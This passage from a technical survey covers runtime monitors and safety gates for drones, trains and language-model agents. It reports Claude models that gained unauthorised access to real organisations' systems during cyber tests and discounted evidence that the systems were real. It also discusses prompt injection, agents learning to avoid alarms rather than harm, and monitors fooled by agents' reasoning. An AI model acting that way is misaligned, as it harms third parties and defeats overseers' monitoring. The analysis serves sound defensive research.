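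The interval model is closest to the ideal monitor on misses in all three. Skurka and colleagues conclude that monitors without a model lack accuracy and compromise safety, but only the regression missed more danger than the ideal monitor. The conformal monitor missed much less danger but raised about three times as many false alarms on the landing task and more than ten times as many in snakes and ladders. Skurka and colleagues attribute this to its design, which was meant for systems without random behaviour, so the comparison doesn't show how conformal prediction performs in general.

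The comparison with an ordinary hidden Markov model is more informative about ranges. On a robot benchmark with 1,001 states, the ordinary model had the same average miss rate as the ideal monitor, 0.761, and its false alarms were almost the same. However, it underestimated the risk in nearly half of the individual cases, usually slightly. Skurka and colleagues then built a benchmark with 15 sections that the system almost never enters. The ordinary model had only a few samples from those sections, so it sometimes reported a low risk there when the true risk was high. The interval model's ranges stayed wide in those sections, so it overestimated the risk instead.

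The method doesn't scale well. In an appendix, Skurka and colleagues report that no method learned a reasonable monitor for a landing benchmark with 10,760 states or for the coarse version of a benchmark with 21,520 states. Runs on the full version of the larger benchmark didn't finish within 12 hours.

### The list of states has to be complete

All of this assumes that the engineers already know every state and every possible transition. Skurka and colleagues state this assumption and suggest using domain knowledge, such as Newtonian physics, to decide which transitions can occur. The data determine only how probable each possible transition is.

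In the three-state example, the monitor can underestimate the risk if the model omits a transition. Suppose that $p$ is 0.2, well inside its range, but that the harmless state can also lead directly to the unsafe one, with probability 0.2. After one blue and one orange reading, the true risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. The monitor still reports 0.30, so its estimate is no longer conservative. Widening the range for $p$ wouldn't correct this error, because the missing transition starts from a different state.

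Of the experiments, the coarse benchmarks come closest to the case of a missing state, because the learner's states no longer match the system's. The convergence proof doesn't apply to them. In coarse snakes and ladders, the interval model underestimated the risk in a significant number of cases, though fewer than the ordinary model did.

A model that can add states during operation, such as the expandable POMDP, might add the missing state, but the proofs above don't cover such models. An engineer could instead add a catch-all state to an interval model and give every transition into it a range of probabilities. The monitor would then use conservative estimates of how often the system enters that state, but its model of what happens there and which readings result would still be a guess.

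### Learning one number inside a fixed rule

A more modest approach is to prove a rule in advance and learn only an unknown quantity in it. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with shields, which are monitors that check each proposed action against a model and replace any they can't prove safe.

Their main example is a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. It is at position $x$ with speed $v$, accelerates at rate $A$, brakes at rate $B$, and chooses an action at least every $T$ seconds. The shield lets it accelerate only if

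$$x + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

The left-hand side is the position where the train would stop if it accelerated for one more period and then braked. Engineers use a theorem prover to show that a train obeying this rule never passes $e$, whatever learned controller proposes the actions.

If the track has an unknown slope, the train may brake less effectively than expected. Suppose it is travelling at 20 metres per second, its brakes provide 1 m/s², and a downhill slope can take away at most 0.5 m/s². The shield has to allow 400 metres for braking. If the train measures the local slope and finds that it takes away at most 0.1 m/s², the shield can allow less. The track may get steeper further on, but if this loss changes by at most 0.0005 m/s² per metre, it can't exceed 0.3 m/s² within the next 400 metres. The train therefore has at least 0.7 m/s² of braking and needs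 at most 286 metres to stop.

The proof covers every valid bound on the slope, so a new measurement changes a number in the rule without requiring a new proof. However, measurement noise can still make the bound too low. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² and engineers allow a one in 100 million chance of error, a single measurement needs a margin of 0.56 m/s², which is worse than knowing only that the effect is at most 0.5 m/s². Averaging 25 measurements taken close together reduces the margin to 0.11 m/s².

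Each such estimate uses part of a fixed safety budget, which limits the total probability of error. By the union bound, a budget of one in a million allows the train to make 100 estimates, each with a one in 100 million chance of being wrong. After that, the train continues to run safely with its existing bounds but can't tighten them further.

Feng and colleagues also let the train learn when to use the budget and which measurements to average, but it must make these choices without access to the measured values. Otherwise it could take a hundred measurements, keep only the lowest and treat a steep track as flat. For a similar reason, it can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

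The theorem guarantees that the system stays safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the budget, if the environment fits the model. In simulations of trains, a robot crossing a river and aircraft avoiding a collision, no shielded system crashed. In the aircraft task, the unshielded controller averaged 987 crashes in training and 25 in testing. The adaptive shield barely lowered the average score in that task, from 6.7 to 6.6, while a shield that couldn't learn lowered it to 4.5. In the river task, the robot had to find a bridge at night, and it never crossed when it couldn't learn its position.

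The experiments had no crashes, as the theorem predicts, because the simulated environments satisfied the shield's assumptions. They therefore don't test those assumptions. If ice halved the train's braking to 0.5 m/s² and the slope reduced it by another 0.3 m/s², the train would need 1,000 metres to stop, but a shield that measured only the slope would allow 286 metres.

### Tubes around a flight path

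In *Trajectory Tracking Runtime Assurance for Systems with Partially Unknown Dynamics*, Cao and Coogan apply a similar idea to a drone landing in an unknown wind. They estimate the wind's force at each altitude with a Gaussian process, a method that fits a curve to measurements and gives a margin of uncertainty at every point, including those between measurements.

They use this margin and the limits of the propellers to calculate a tube around the planned path. The drone can stay inside the tube in any wind within the margin, with probability at least $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is chosen in advance. The tube gets wider where the drone has few measurements. When the tube is about to extend more than a set distance from the path (0.3 in their simulation), the drone measures the wind again and calculates a new path and tube.

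In the simulation, the first tube was too wide to guarantee a safe landing, but later measurements narrowed it until the drone landed safely. Each calculation took 0.08 to 0.2 seconds, fast enough for the drone, which needed a new one every 0.75 to 2 seconds.

Cao and Coogan prove that the drone never strays from its current path by more than the set distance. Each new path starts from wherever the drone is at that moment, so the drone could still drift far from its original path in small steps. A safe landing is guaranteed only once the tube of allowed positions around a path ends entirely inside the landing area.

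The probability $1-\eta$ also depends on how smoothly the wind varies with altitude. The engineer expresses this by choosing a kernel, a function that determines how strongly the forces at two altitudes are related. If the kernel assumes gradual change, the force from a thin layer of strong wind between two measurements could fall well outside the margin. Feng and colleagues object that such assumptions are almost impossible to validate by experiment. They also assume a limit on how quickly a slope can change, but a railway can check that limit by surveying the track.

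### What any gate can guarantee when the state is hidden

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines when a safety guarantee holds regardless of what proposes the actions. In its setup, an untrusted generator, such as a learned controller, proposes actions to a gate, which either admits each proposal or hands control to a fallback.

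A gate that tests each proposal separately, and admits any given unsafe one with a probability of only 5 per cent, isn't sound if the generator tries again after each rejection. If ten unsafe proposals have independent test errors, the gate admits at least one with probability 0.40, and with 50 proposals the probability is 0.92. The generator doesn't need to be malicious for this to happen, because retrying is a normal way to plan.

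The gate should first calculate a set of permitted actions, and engineers should limit the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. An action is safe here if it satisfies the contract and leaves the fallback able to take over. Wan and colleagues prove that the worst generator's chance of getting an unsafe proposal through is exactly the probability that the set contains an unsafe action, and retrying doesn't raise it.

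For a whole run, they prove that

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

The gate keeps a set of states that the system might be in, and $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state is ever outside it. $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the gate, at step $t$, permits an action that is unsafe in one of those states. If the gate checks safety exactly and without randomness, every $\varepsilon_t$ is zero. $\eta$ is the probability that the safety case from design time doesn't hold, for example because the fallback fails.

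The result assumes that the generator can act only through the gate. The design-time safety case must also show that the system keeps its contract, except with probability $\eta$, as long as every executed proposal is safe and the fallback starts only while the gate's permitted sets have so far been sound. A third, technical assumption about the sets of actions always holds if the list of possible actions is finite. Finally, the limit $\Gamma$ must hold for every generator. An estimator calibrated on flights with one controller may not ensure this, since another controller could take the aircraft into conditions that the calibration flights never reached.

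Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on every possible gate. Take an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the gate withholds the action in the safe state, and $\alpha$ the probability that its permitted set contains something unsafe in the other. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any set of readings. Then

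$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

The gate's decision depends only on the readings, so its probability of permitting the action can differ between the two states by at most $\delta$. If it permits the action with probability $1-\beta$ in the safe state, it does so with probability at least $1-\beta-\delta$ in the unsafe state.

The software bug shared by two computers is the extreme case, because the comparator's readings are the same with and without the bug and $\delta$ is therefore zero. A gate that lets the healthy system continue 99 per cent of the time must also let the faulty one continue at least 99 per cent of the time, however many readings it uses. A test input that exposes the bug on 90 per cent of checks and never raises a false alarm would increase $\delta$ to 0.9 and reduce that minimum to 9 per cent.

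Engineers can still operate such a system safely if they prove at design time that the dangerous state can't occur, or if they permit only actions that are safe in both states. Otherwise the gate has to use the fallback. All three options require someone to have included the dangerous state in the model. If it's missing, the gate can't count it among the possible states and may permit an action that is unsafe in it.

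### The chance that the model is the wrong kind

These guarantees have a common form. Let "right" mean that the real system belongs to the class of models that a proof covers. The total probability of harm is then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \text{right}) + P(\text{wrong}).$$

This follows from splitting harm into the cases where the class is right and those where it is wrong, and assuming the worst in the latter. The methods differ in what they require of the class:

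| Method | What "right" requires |
|---|---|
| Ruchkin and colleagues | The safety proof is valid, and the calibration data resemble operation |
| Skurka and colleagues | The list of states and transitions is complete, and the true probabilities lie inside the ranges |
| Feng and colleagues | Braking, noise and the limits on the slope are as specified |
| Cao and Coogan | The wind varies as smoothly as the kernel assumes |
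| Wan and colleagues | The design-time safety case is valid, and nothing bypasses the gate |

Suppose the probability of harm is 0.0001 if the model class is right, and the probability that the class is wrong is 0.01. The bound on the probability of harm is the sum, 0.0101, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the class is wrong. If engineers gathered enough data to make the first probability a hundred times smaller, the bound would fall only to 0.010001. Halving the chance that the class is wrong would lower the bound to 0.0051, but engineers may not know how to do that.

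None of these methods calculates that 0.01 from inside the model. A belief over listed states adds up to one, which leaves no probability for unlisted states, and a confidence interval for a slope assumes that the slope is the right quantity to measure. Ruchkin and colleagues come closest, since one of their monitors checks whether recent observations fit the model's equations. This check can reduce the chance of unknowingly relying on a wrong model, but it doesn't detect a wrong model that fits the observations. In Wan and colleagues' bound, an error in the safety case belongs in $\eta$, which whoever produces the safety case must calculate. An engineer could estimate the figure from how often similar models have been wrong, but would have to decide which models count as similar, a problem that also affects estimates for unlisted conditions.

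The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that a wrong model always leads to harm. If harm follows only 10 per cent of the time, a wrong model contributes 0.001 to the risk, which is still ten times the risk within the model. Engineers can make harm less likely when the model is wrong, even without knowing what is wrong with it, by using monitors and a fallback that don't depend on the model, like the position monitors on the Collins aircraft.

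The two kinds of risk also affect a fleet differently. Over 1,000 flights, a risk of 0.0001 per flight causes an average of 0.1 losses, spread at random. A wrong model affects every flight that relies on it. With the figures above, there is a 99 per cent chance of no losses from this source and a 1 per cent chance of about 100, so the average of one loss describes neither outcome. If the model is wrong, an operator who flies the drones one at a time and grounds the fleet after the first loss would lose one drone instead of about 100.

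## Applying the combination to AI agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or a payment system, and reading the results. It can serve as the untrusted controller in a Simplex architecture. Nobody can verify the model, but it acts on other systems only through tool calls, and software can intercept each call before the tool runs. Most of the other parts are harder to provide for an agent than for a drone.

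An agent's state includes the files it has read, the instructions it has received and what its user actually wanted, so nobody can list every possible state. Its actions are also open-ended, because a single tool for running commands can do almost anything. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) suggests that listing states may be more feasible, reporting that agents' records contain only 6 to 42 kinds of action and that one state machine fitted the records of four chat models on a customer-service benchmark. However, a state machine can fit many records by allowing too many sequences of actions, and "edit file" is the same kind of action whether the file is a draft or a list of passwords.

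A monitor for an AI agent observes mostly text. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) turns an agent's messages and tool arguments into events labelled with the type of personal data and the purpose of using it, so that a monitor can check them against European data protection law. These labels can be wrong. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) adds that the monitor's observations of a run must keep the information the rule depends on. For example, a monitor that receives only a log of file names can't check a rule about file contents.

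### Editing files in a test environment

Suppose a company lets an agent repair a program but allows it to change files only in a folder called "test", which holds a disposable copy of the program. The contract assumes that the folder really holds a disposable copy and guarantees that the agent writes only inside it.

| Notion | Drone | File-editing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The obstacle sensor is correct | The test folder is a disposable copy |
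| Guarantee | The drone avoids the obstacle | Every write lands in the test folder |
| Observation | A vibration warning | A tool call or its result |
| Belief | Probability that a motor has failed | Probability that the folder holds live data |
| Fallback | Land | Refuse the call and ask a person |

The monitor can check the guarantee exactly, provided it determines which file a write will actually change. A file in the test folder may be a link to a file elsewhere, so comparing the write's path with the folder's name isn't enough.

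The assumption that the "test" folder is a copy needs a separate check. If an administrator mistakenly attaches the live folder under the name "test", every write goes to the permitted folder and destroys real data. A program outside the agent's control could make the copy, then check that the folder's storage identifier matches the copy's.

If that check isn't available, the monitor can estimate the probability that the folder is live. Suppose one session in 1,000 has the live folder attached instead of a copy (all figures here are invented). The agent lists the files and finds that someone else changed one a minute ago, which has a probability of 0.5 in a live folder and 0.001 in a copy. The probability that the folder is live rises from 0.001 to about 0.33, but a fixed rule about paths would still allow the next write. If damaging live data is 100 times as bad as asking an unnecessary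 question, the agent should ask once the probability passes about 0.01.

Refusing a call is a better fallback than most aircraft have, because an agent can stop acting, while an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. Refusal isn't always safe, though, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

The monitor should fix the set of permitted actions in advance, as Wan and colleagues recommend, because the agent can read a refusal and try something else. A rule such as "all writes that land in the test folder" can define this set, since nobody can list every permitted command.

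### Contracts on tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor that applies assume-guarantee contracts to an agent's sequence of tool calls. The assumption may refer only to things the agent doesn't decide, such as tool results and permissions. The contract's status is "idle" if the assumption has permanently failed, "fail" if the guarantee has permanently failed, and "active" otherwise. Under vacuous satisfaction, a contract whose assumption failed would count as satisfied, but ContrAgent gives that case its own status. It blocks the call when the status is "idle" or "fail".

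One contract requires approval before a refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund, the monitor rejects the call before any money moves and reports to the agent which contract the call would have broken.

Xiao and colleagues tested the monitor on customer-service tasks in seven domains, each with a written procedure. The table gives averages for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

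| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98 per cent. This is the usual benefit of a Simplex architecture, whose safety argument still holds when the controller changes.

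The contracts did less well against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. On recorded runs from 22 models, they cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. Of the attacks they missed, 82 per cent involved no malicious tool call, for example because the harm was in the agent's reply. The rest used tool calls with legitimate argument values. Xiao and colleagues also took the list of legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a company deploying an agent wouldn't have.

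Guarantees for open-ended work are hard to write. *Soteria* (2026) gives each tool its own contract and adds rules that cover the whole run. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only after looking it up. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) defines a class of acceptable outcomes instead of a required sequence of steps, and the class can include fallbacks such as declining to answer or escalating the case to a person. If escalation is always acceptable, however, an agent can satisfy the contract by escalating every case, so the contract needs to limit when escalation counts.

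### When a check gives no answer

In the file example, the storage check might time out. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a "runtime assurance contract" that specifies what should happen then. It is a tuple of six parts, $\langle \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{K}, \Pi, \mathcal{H}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{G} \rangle$:

- $\mathcal{B}$, a boundary that returns "allow", "require review" or "deny" for each proposed action
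- $\mathcal{K}$, a rule for which component may carry out which task
- $\Pi$, a policy that chooses the next step, such as retrying, escalating, acting or stopping
- $\mathcal{H}$, the people with authority to review, including their deadlines and workload
- $\mathcal{E}$, the record that every step must leave
- $\mathcal{G}$, a set of mandatory checks, called gates

Each gate returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure or $\bot$ for unknown. The agent may act only if

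$$[\delta = \text{act}] \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{g} [g = 1],$$

where $\delta$ is the step chosen by $\Pi$ and $g$ ranges over the gates that apply. An unknown result isn't 1, so it blocks the action just as a failure does. If the storage check times out, the agent can't write until the check succeeds or a person with the authority to do so resolves the problem.

This strictness prevents failures that can occur when a system instead adds up weighted risk scores and acts if the total is low. In an example Zabolotnii found in a vendor's documentation, the system quarantines a message once its total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85 per cent likely to be asking for credentials scores only 0.38 if the other signals are zero, so it gets through. A check that never ran would presumably add nothing to the total, so switching one off would make an action look safer.

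For yes-or-no signals, Zabolotnii proves that the score makes the same decisions as the gates exactly when its threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, if each signal sometimes occurs alone. Any single warning then causes a refusal, and good results on other signals can't outweigh it.

The contract specifies a policy and, as Zabolotnii states, is not a deployed enforcement engine. The evidence for it comes from constructed cases. In a study of file writes by a coding agent, the gates initially let through 7 of 87 planted violations. After Zabolotnii improved the checks, the gates let through none. But when a language model from another company wrote new cases without seeing the checks, 16 of the 62 violations that the checks should have caught got through. A well-tuned score let through the same 16, because neither the gates nor the score can act on a warning that no check produces.

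A monitor should not treat every unresolved result as a failure. The monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) intervenes when an agent breaks a rule, but only adds to a watchdog count when a result is inconclusive. This is sensible for a rule such as "never write outside the test folder". An agent that has obeyed the rule so far could still break it later, so the result stays inconclusive, and blocking inconclusive results would stop every agent at its first step. A timed-out storage check is different because the answer already exists and the monitor failed to get it.

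### Learning how an agent behaves

The work described so far uses fixed rules. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) adds a probabilistic model learned from an agent's past runs. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no questions relevant to safety, and each feasible combination of answers becomes a state. For a household robot, the questions might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The method counts the transitions between states in recorded runs to build a Markov chain. Before each decision, a model checker calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and the monitor intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

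This example shows how that would work for the file-editing agent, using invented probabilities. In the "inside" state, the agent's latest call stayed in the test folder. In "looking", it read something outside the folder. In "breach", the agent has written outside the folder, and in "done", the task has ended.

| From | Inside | Looking | Done | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |
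| Looking | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities of eventually reaching "breach" from "inside" and "looking". Then

$$a = 0.90a + 0.02b, \qquad b = 0.50a + 0.30b + 0.10,$$

which gives $a \approx 0.03$ and $b \approx 0.17$. The probability of staying safe is about 0.97 from "inside" and 0.83 from "looking". With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor intervenes as soon as the agent looks outside the folder.

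If the records contained 20 steps from "looking" and no breach, simple counting would put the probability of a breach at zero. Wang and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary count to every transition that engineers consider possible. The probability of a breach then becomes 1/24, or about 0.04. Transitions that engineers have ruled out stay at zero. If engineers assumed that an agent always looks outside before writing there, the model could never predict a breach directly from "inside".

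In this example, a hard rule would stop the write anyway. Prediction is more useful when each action is permitted but the combination is dangerous, such as leaving the kitchen with the stove on.

For the household tasks, Wang and colleagues used a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either halted the robot or added a warning to the prompt and let the model reconsider.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
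|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest halting rule prevented most unsafe runs, but it did so by stopping most of the work. With warnings instead, agents completed about as many tasks as under the loosest halting rule and had half as many unsafe runs.

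They also tested the method on a simulated self-driving car, whose controller isn't a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and warned before every violation, but the warnings came between 15.84 and 0.01 seconds ahead, and the shortest left no time to act. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe case.

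The method has a statistical guarantee that the calculated probability is close to the true one, but the experiments used too few recorded runs for it to apply. They used 30 per task, and the household models would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 to be 95 per cent confident of an error below 0.1. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would cover only errors in estimating the chain. If the chosen facts omit something that matters, the chain is the wrong kind of model, and the resulting error contributes to the second term of the two-term bound on harm. I would add that a warning changes what the agent does next, so a chain learned from unmonitored runs describes slightly different behaviour from that of the monitored agent.

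*SafetyDrift* (2026) defines its states by how much data the agent has accessed, how powerful its tools are and whether its actions can be undone. Its monitor detected 94.7 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 11.8 per cent of cases. At those rates, if one run in 100 were heading for a violation, only about one alarm in 13 would be genuine. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds a test of whether a Markov chain fits an agent's records. It seems sensible to run this test before trusting the chain's forecasts.

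### Fixed rules with uncertain facts

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to combining fixed contracts with beliefs. Its rules are fixed, but the facts in them can have probabilities. Suppose an agent may not send confidential information to an outside service, and its request draws on two messages that a classifier gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of being confidential. A monitor that applies a limit of 0.5 to each message separately would let the request through. By the union bound, the probability that at least one message is confidential could be as high as 0.70, so a monitor that applies the same limit to the whole request would block it.

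Their method calculates such upper bounds over a whole run without assuming that the classifier's errors are independent. But it assumes that an attacker can't influence those errors, which is a strong assumption when the attacker may have written the text being classified. Zabolotnii cites a test of another monitor, which scored the harmfulness of an agent's actions out of 10. A fake user message lowered the average score of one harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7.

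A monitor that is a language model may also share the agent's weaknesses. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90 per cent of the tasks where at least one did. At that rate, two agents that each fail in 10 per cent of tasks would fail together in about 9.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their failures were independent. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company did not reduce it significantly further.

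### Thresholds set by testing

Almost every monitor described here has a threshold that someone chose by looking at test results. In a research agenda published in October 2026, Zheng and colleagues warn that such a threshold is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee. In their scheme, verification determines which conditions must hold, and testing sets the numbers that no proof can supply. They want engineers to keep the two kinds of evidence distinguishable because each supports a different part of the decision to intervene. They also note that a change in operating conditions may invalidate the test results behind a threshold.

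Suppose a threshold caught all 300 unsafe runs in a test. That result supports, with 95 per cent confidence, a miss rate below about 1 per cent for similar runs. If the company then replaces the agent's language model, the estimate applies only to the old agent, but a proof that the gate refuses every write outside the test folder still holds.

Zheng and colleagues' agenda concerns cars, drones and robots, but much of it resembles Zabolotnii's contract. In both, a powerful model proposes actions, and whether it may carry them out depends on separate checks. Components should report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, instead of passing on a doubtful answer as fact. The main difference is that the agenda relies on a verified safe controller, which for a car might be emergency braking. A software agent usually has no such controller and can only refuse or undo an action. The agenda also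 tries to connect requirements, tests, proofs and monitors, a connection that *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) identifies as missing from most work on monitoring agents.

### Models that were told they had no internet access

Unchecked assumptions can lead to real incidents. In tests of Anthropic's Claude models, the models had no internet access according to their prompts, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that the models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during the tests. It later found a fourth incident.

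Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to their surroundings as a simulation. In September 2026, it revised this view in a fuller assessment, which concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards explanations that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

The safety of the exercise depended on the test environment being isolated, so its isolation was an assumption in the contract sense. The sentence in the prompt did not make that assumption true. A network check from outside the model could have found the open connection before the test began. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

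The case also shows why the agent shouldn't be the one to confirm its own assumptions. One research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic showed other copies of the same model individual tool results without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So the tool results contained evidence that the surroundings weren't simulated, but the model discounted it during the task.

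A monitor that relies on the agent's account can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Its new monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour. To avoid this mistake in the file example, the monitor can get the storage identifier from the system that created the folder and ignore the agent's opinion about whether the data are real.

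Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Checking the stated assumption about the network would have exposed the open connection here too, but it wouldn't have fixed the specification, which set no limit on targets.

### Does a catch-all state help?

A catch-all state for an agent would cover behaviour unlike anything in its past runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues' drift score works similarly, with a weight of 0.6 on broken rules and 0.4 on the difference between the agent's recent actions and a reference record. An agent that breaks no rules but behaves completely differently from the record scores 0.4, whether it has found a clever repair or is following an attacker's instructions.

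Unfamiliar behaviour in a drone usually means that something is wrong, but much of an AI agent's unfamiliar behaviour will be useful, because companies use agents partly to find solutions that nobody thought of. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs enter the catch-all state, and that 97 of these are useful and 3 are harmful. Suppose also that 2 other harmful runs look ordinary. Stopping every unfamiliar run would prevent 3 of the 5 harmful results but lose 97 useful ones.

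A milder response works better. In the catch-all state, the agent could keep reading files and editing a copy that the company can restore, but it would need approval for anything irreversible, such as a payment or a message to a customer. If 20 of the 97 useful runs and all 3 harmful ones need such an action, reviewers check 23 runs and the other 77 continue. This depends on being able to undo the agent's work, and file edits are much easier to undo than a flight.

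Behaviour adapted to the monitor is the hardest to deal with. An attacker who knows which runs look normal can imitate them, as an opponent can imitate normal sensor readings, and the belief in the catch-all state then never rises. The same could happen without an attacker if developers penalise alarms in training, since the agent may learn to avoid the alarms and not the harm. In the example, all 5 harmful runs would then look ordinary, and an operator could easily mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement. A gate that requires approval for every irreversible action, familiar or not, would still stop those runs for review, but reviewers would also have to approve all the ordinary ones.

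## How these hybrids are tested and assessed

Counting alarms isn't enough to assess a monitor, because a fall in their number can mean that the system has become safer or that the monitor now misses more. A system that combines fixed contracts with a learned model may identify every listed state correctly but miss unlisted ones, or detect an unlisted condition but select a poor action. Even if it identifies states correctly, detects unlisted conditions and selects good actions, it may be no safer than a system with fixed contracts and a simple fallback.

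| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Is the model right about the listed states? | Calibration |
| Does the monitor notice unlisted conditions? | Missed alarms, false alarms and detection delay |
| Does the system then act well? | Losses avoided |
| Does the combination beat contracts with a simple fallback? | Losses, and the share of time the main controller stays in use, for both designs on the same runs |

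To check a model's calibration, meaning whether its probabilities match actual frequencies, testers need to know the true state, either from simulation or from inspecting the equipment afterwards. Calibration alone is a weak test. If a computer is in a failed state on 2 per cent of all steps, a model that always reports a 0.02 probability of failure is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the failure.

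### A worked comparison

Suppose testers fly a drone on 1,000 simulated missions. On 20 of them, they introduce a condition that isn't in the drone's model and will destroy the drone unless it lands. The figures are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted condition | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Ordinary mission | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The monitor misses 20 per cent of unlisted conditions and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of ordinary missions. About a quarter of its 65 alarms are genuine. It classifies 94.7 per cent of all missions correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 98 per cent, so overall accuracy is a poor measure when unlisted conditions are rare.

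An alarm must also come early enough for the drone to land. If the condition destroys the drone after ten seconds and landing takes four, an alarm after the sixth second is too late. If 4 of the 16 genuine alarms are too late, the drone survives 12 of the 20 conditions. The average delay could still be only three seconds, so testers should report how many alarms came in time as well as the average.

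Now compare a drone without a learned model, which lands whenever it can't confirm its contract's assumptions. Suppose it lands in time on 15 of the 20 dangerous missions, and needlessly on 196 of the ordinary ones. If an early landing cuts a mission in half on average, the results are:

| | Learned monitor | Simple fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Drones lost | 8 | 5 |
| Early landings | 65 | 211 |
| Time the main controller is in use | 97% | 89% |

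Without a monitor, the operator would lose 20 drones. The learned monitor prevents 12 of those losses and the simple fallback prevents 15. The simple fallback is the better design unless an early landing costs more than about a fiftieth as much as a lost drone, in which case the learned monitor is better.

Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the two designs interrupt missions at different rates. With a lower alarm threshold, the learned monitor would also land drones early on a fifth of the ordinary missions, and it might then lose fewer than five drones. Testers should vary both thresholds and compare losses at the same number of early landings. The household-robot tests of ProbGuard did part of this by reporting both unsafe runs and completed tasks at several thresholds.

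### What the flexible-contract project tested

Madni's chapter in Wade and colleagues was one of seven proposals, out of 33, that the Systems Engineering Research Center funded in a call for early-stage research. In slides from November 2019 on the work that followed, Madni and colleagues list three uses for their testbed, including demonstrating a prototype drone whose actions a POMDP could control.

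Two of the reported experiments used hardware. In the first, the POMDP's obstacle-avoidance algorithm ran on a quadcopter's flight computer, a Raspberry Pi 3, alongside the autopilot with no loss of performance. A small, cheap computer can therefore handle the calculation, at least for a model of that size. The second was meant to have the POMDP steer a quadcopter around obstacles. The team wrote its own GPS driver and got the quadcopter to fly indoors on autopilot, but the motors vibrated so much that it couldn't stay stable long enough to run the obstacle avoidance.

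The team describes the vibration as a vehicle problem unrelated to the POMDP. That seems fair, but there is still no result for obstacle avoidance in sustained flight. The drone model in the 2018 technical report by Madni and colleagues includes vibration among its observations and has a "health issue" state for abnormal readings. A quadcopter that shook too much to fly was a real disruption, and the team could have measured whether the model detected it and how quickly. The slides don't mention such a test.

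In simple scenarios where the drone can observe everything, the team found the POMDP equivalent to a rule-based system. This is expected mathematically, because if the drone always knows its state, the belief assigns that state a probability of 1 and the policy reduces to a table with one action for each state. Any advantage over fixed rules has to come from scenarios in which the drone is unsure of its state, so testers need to compare the two designs there.

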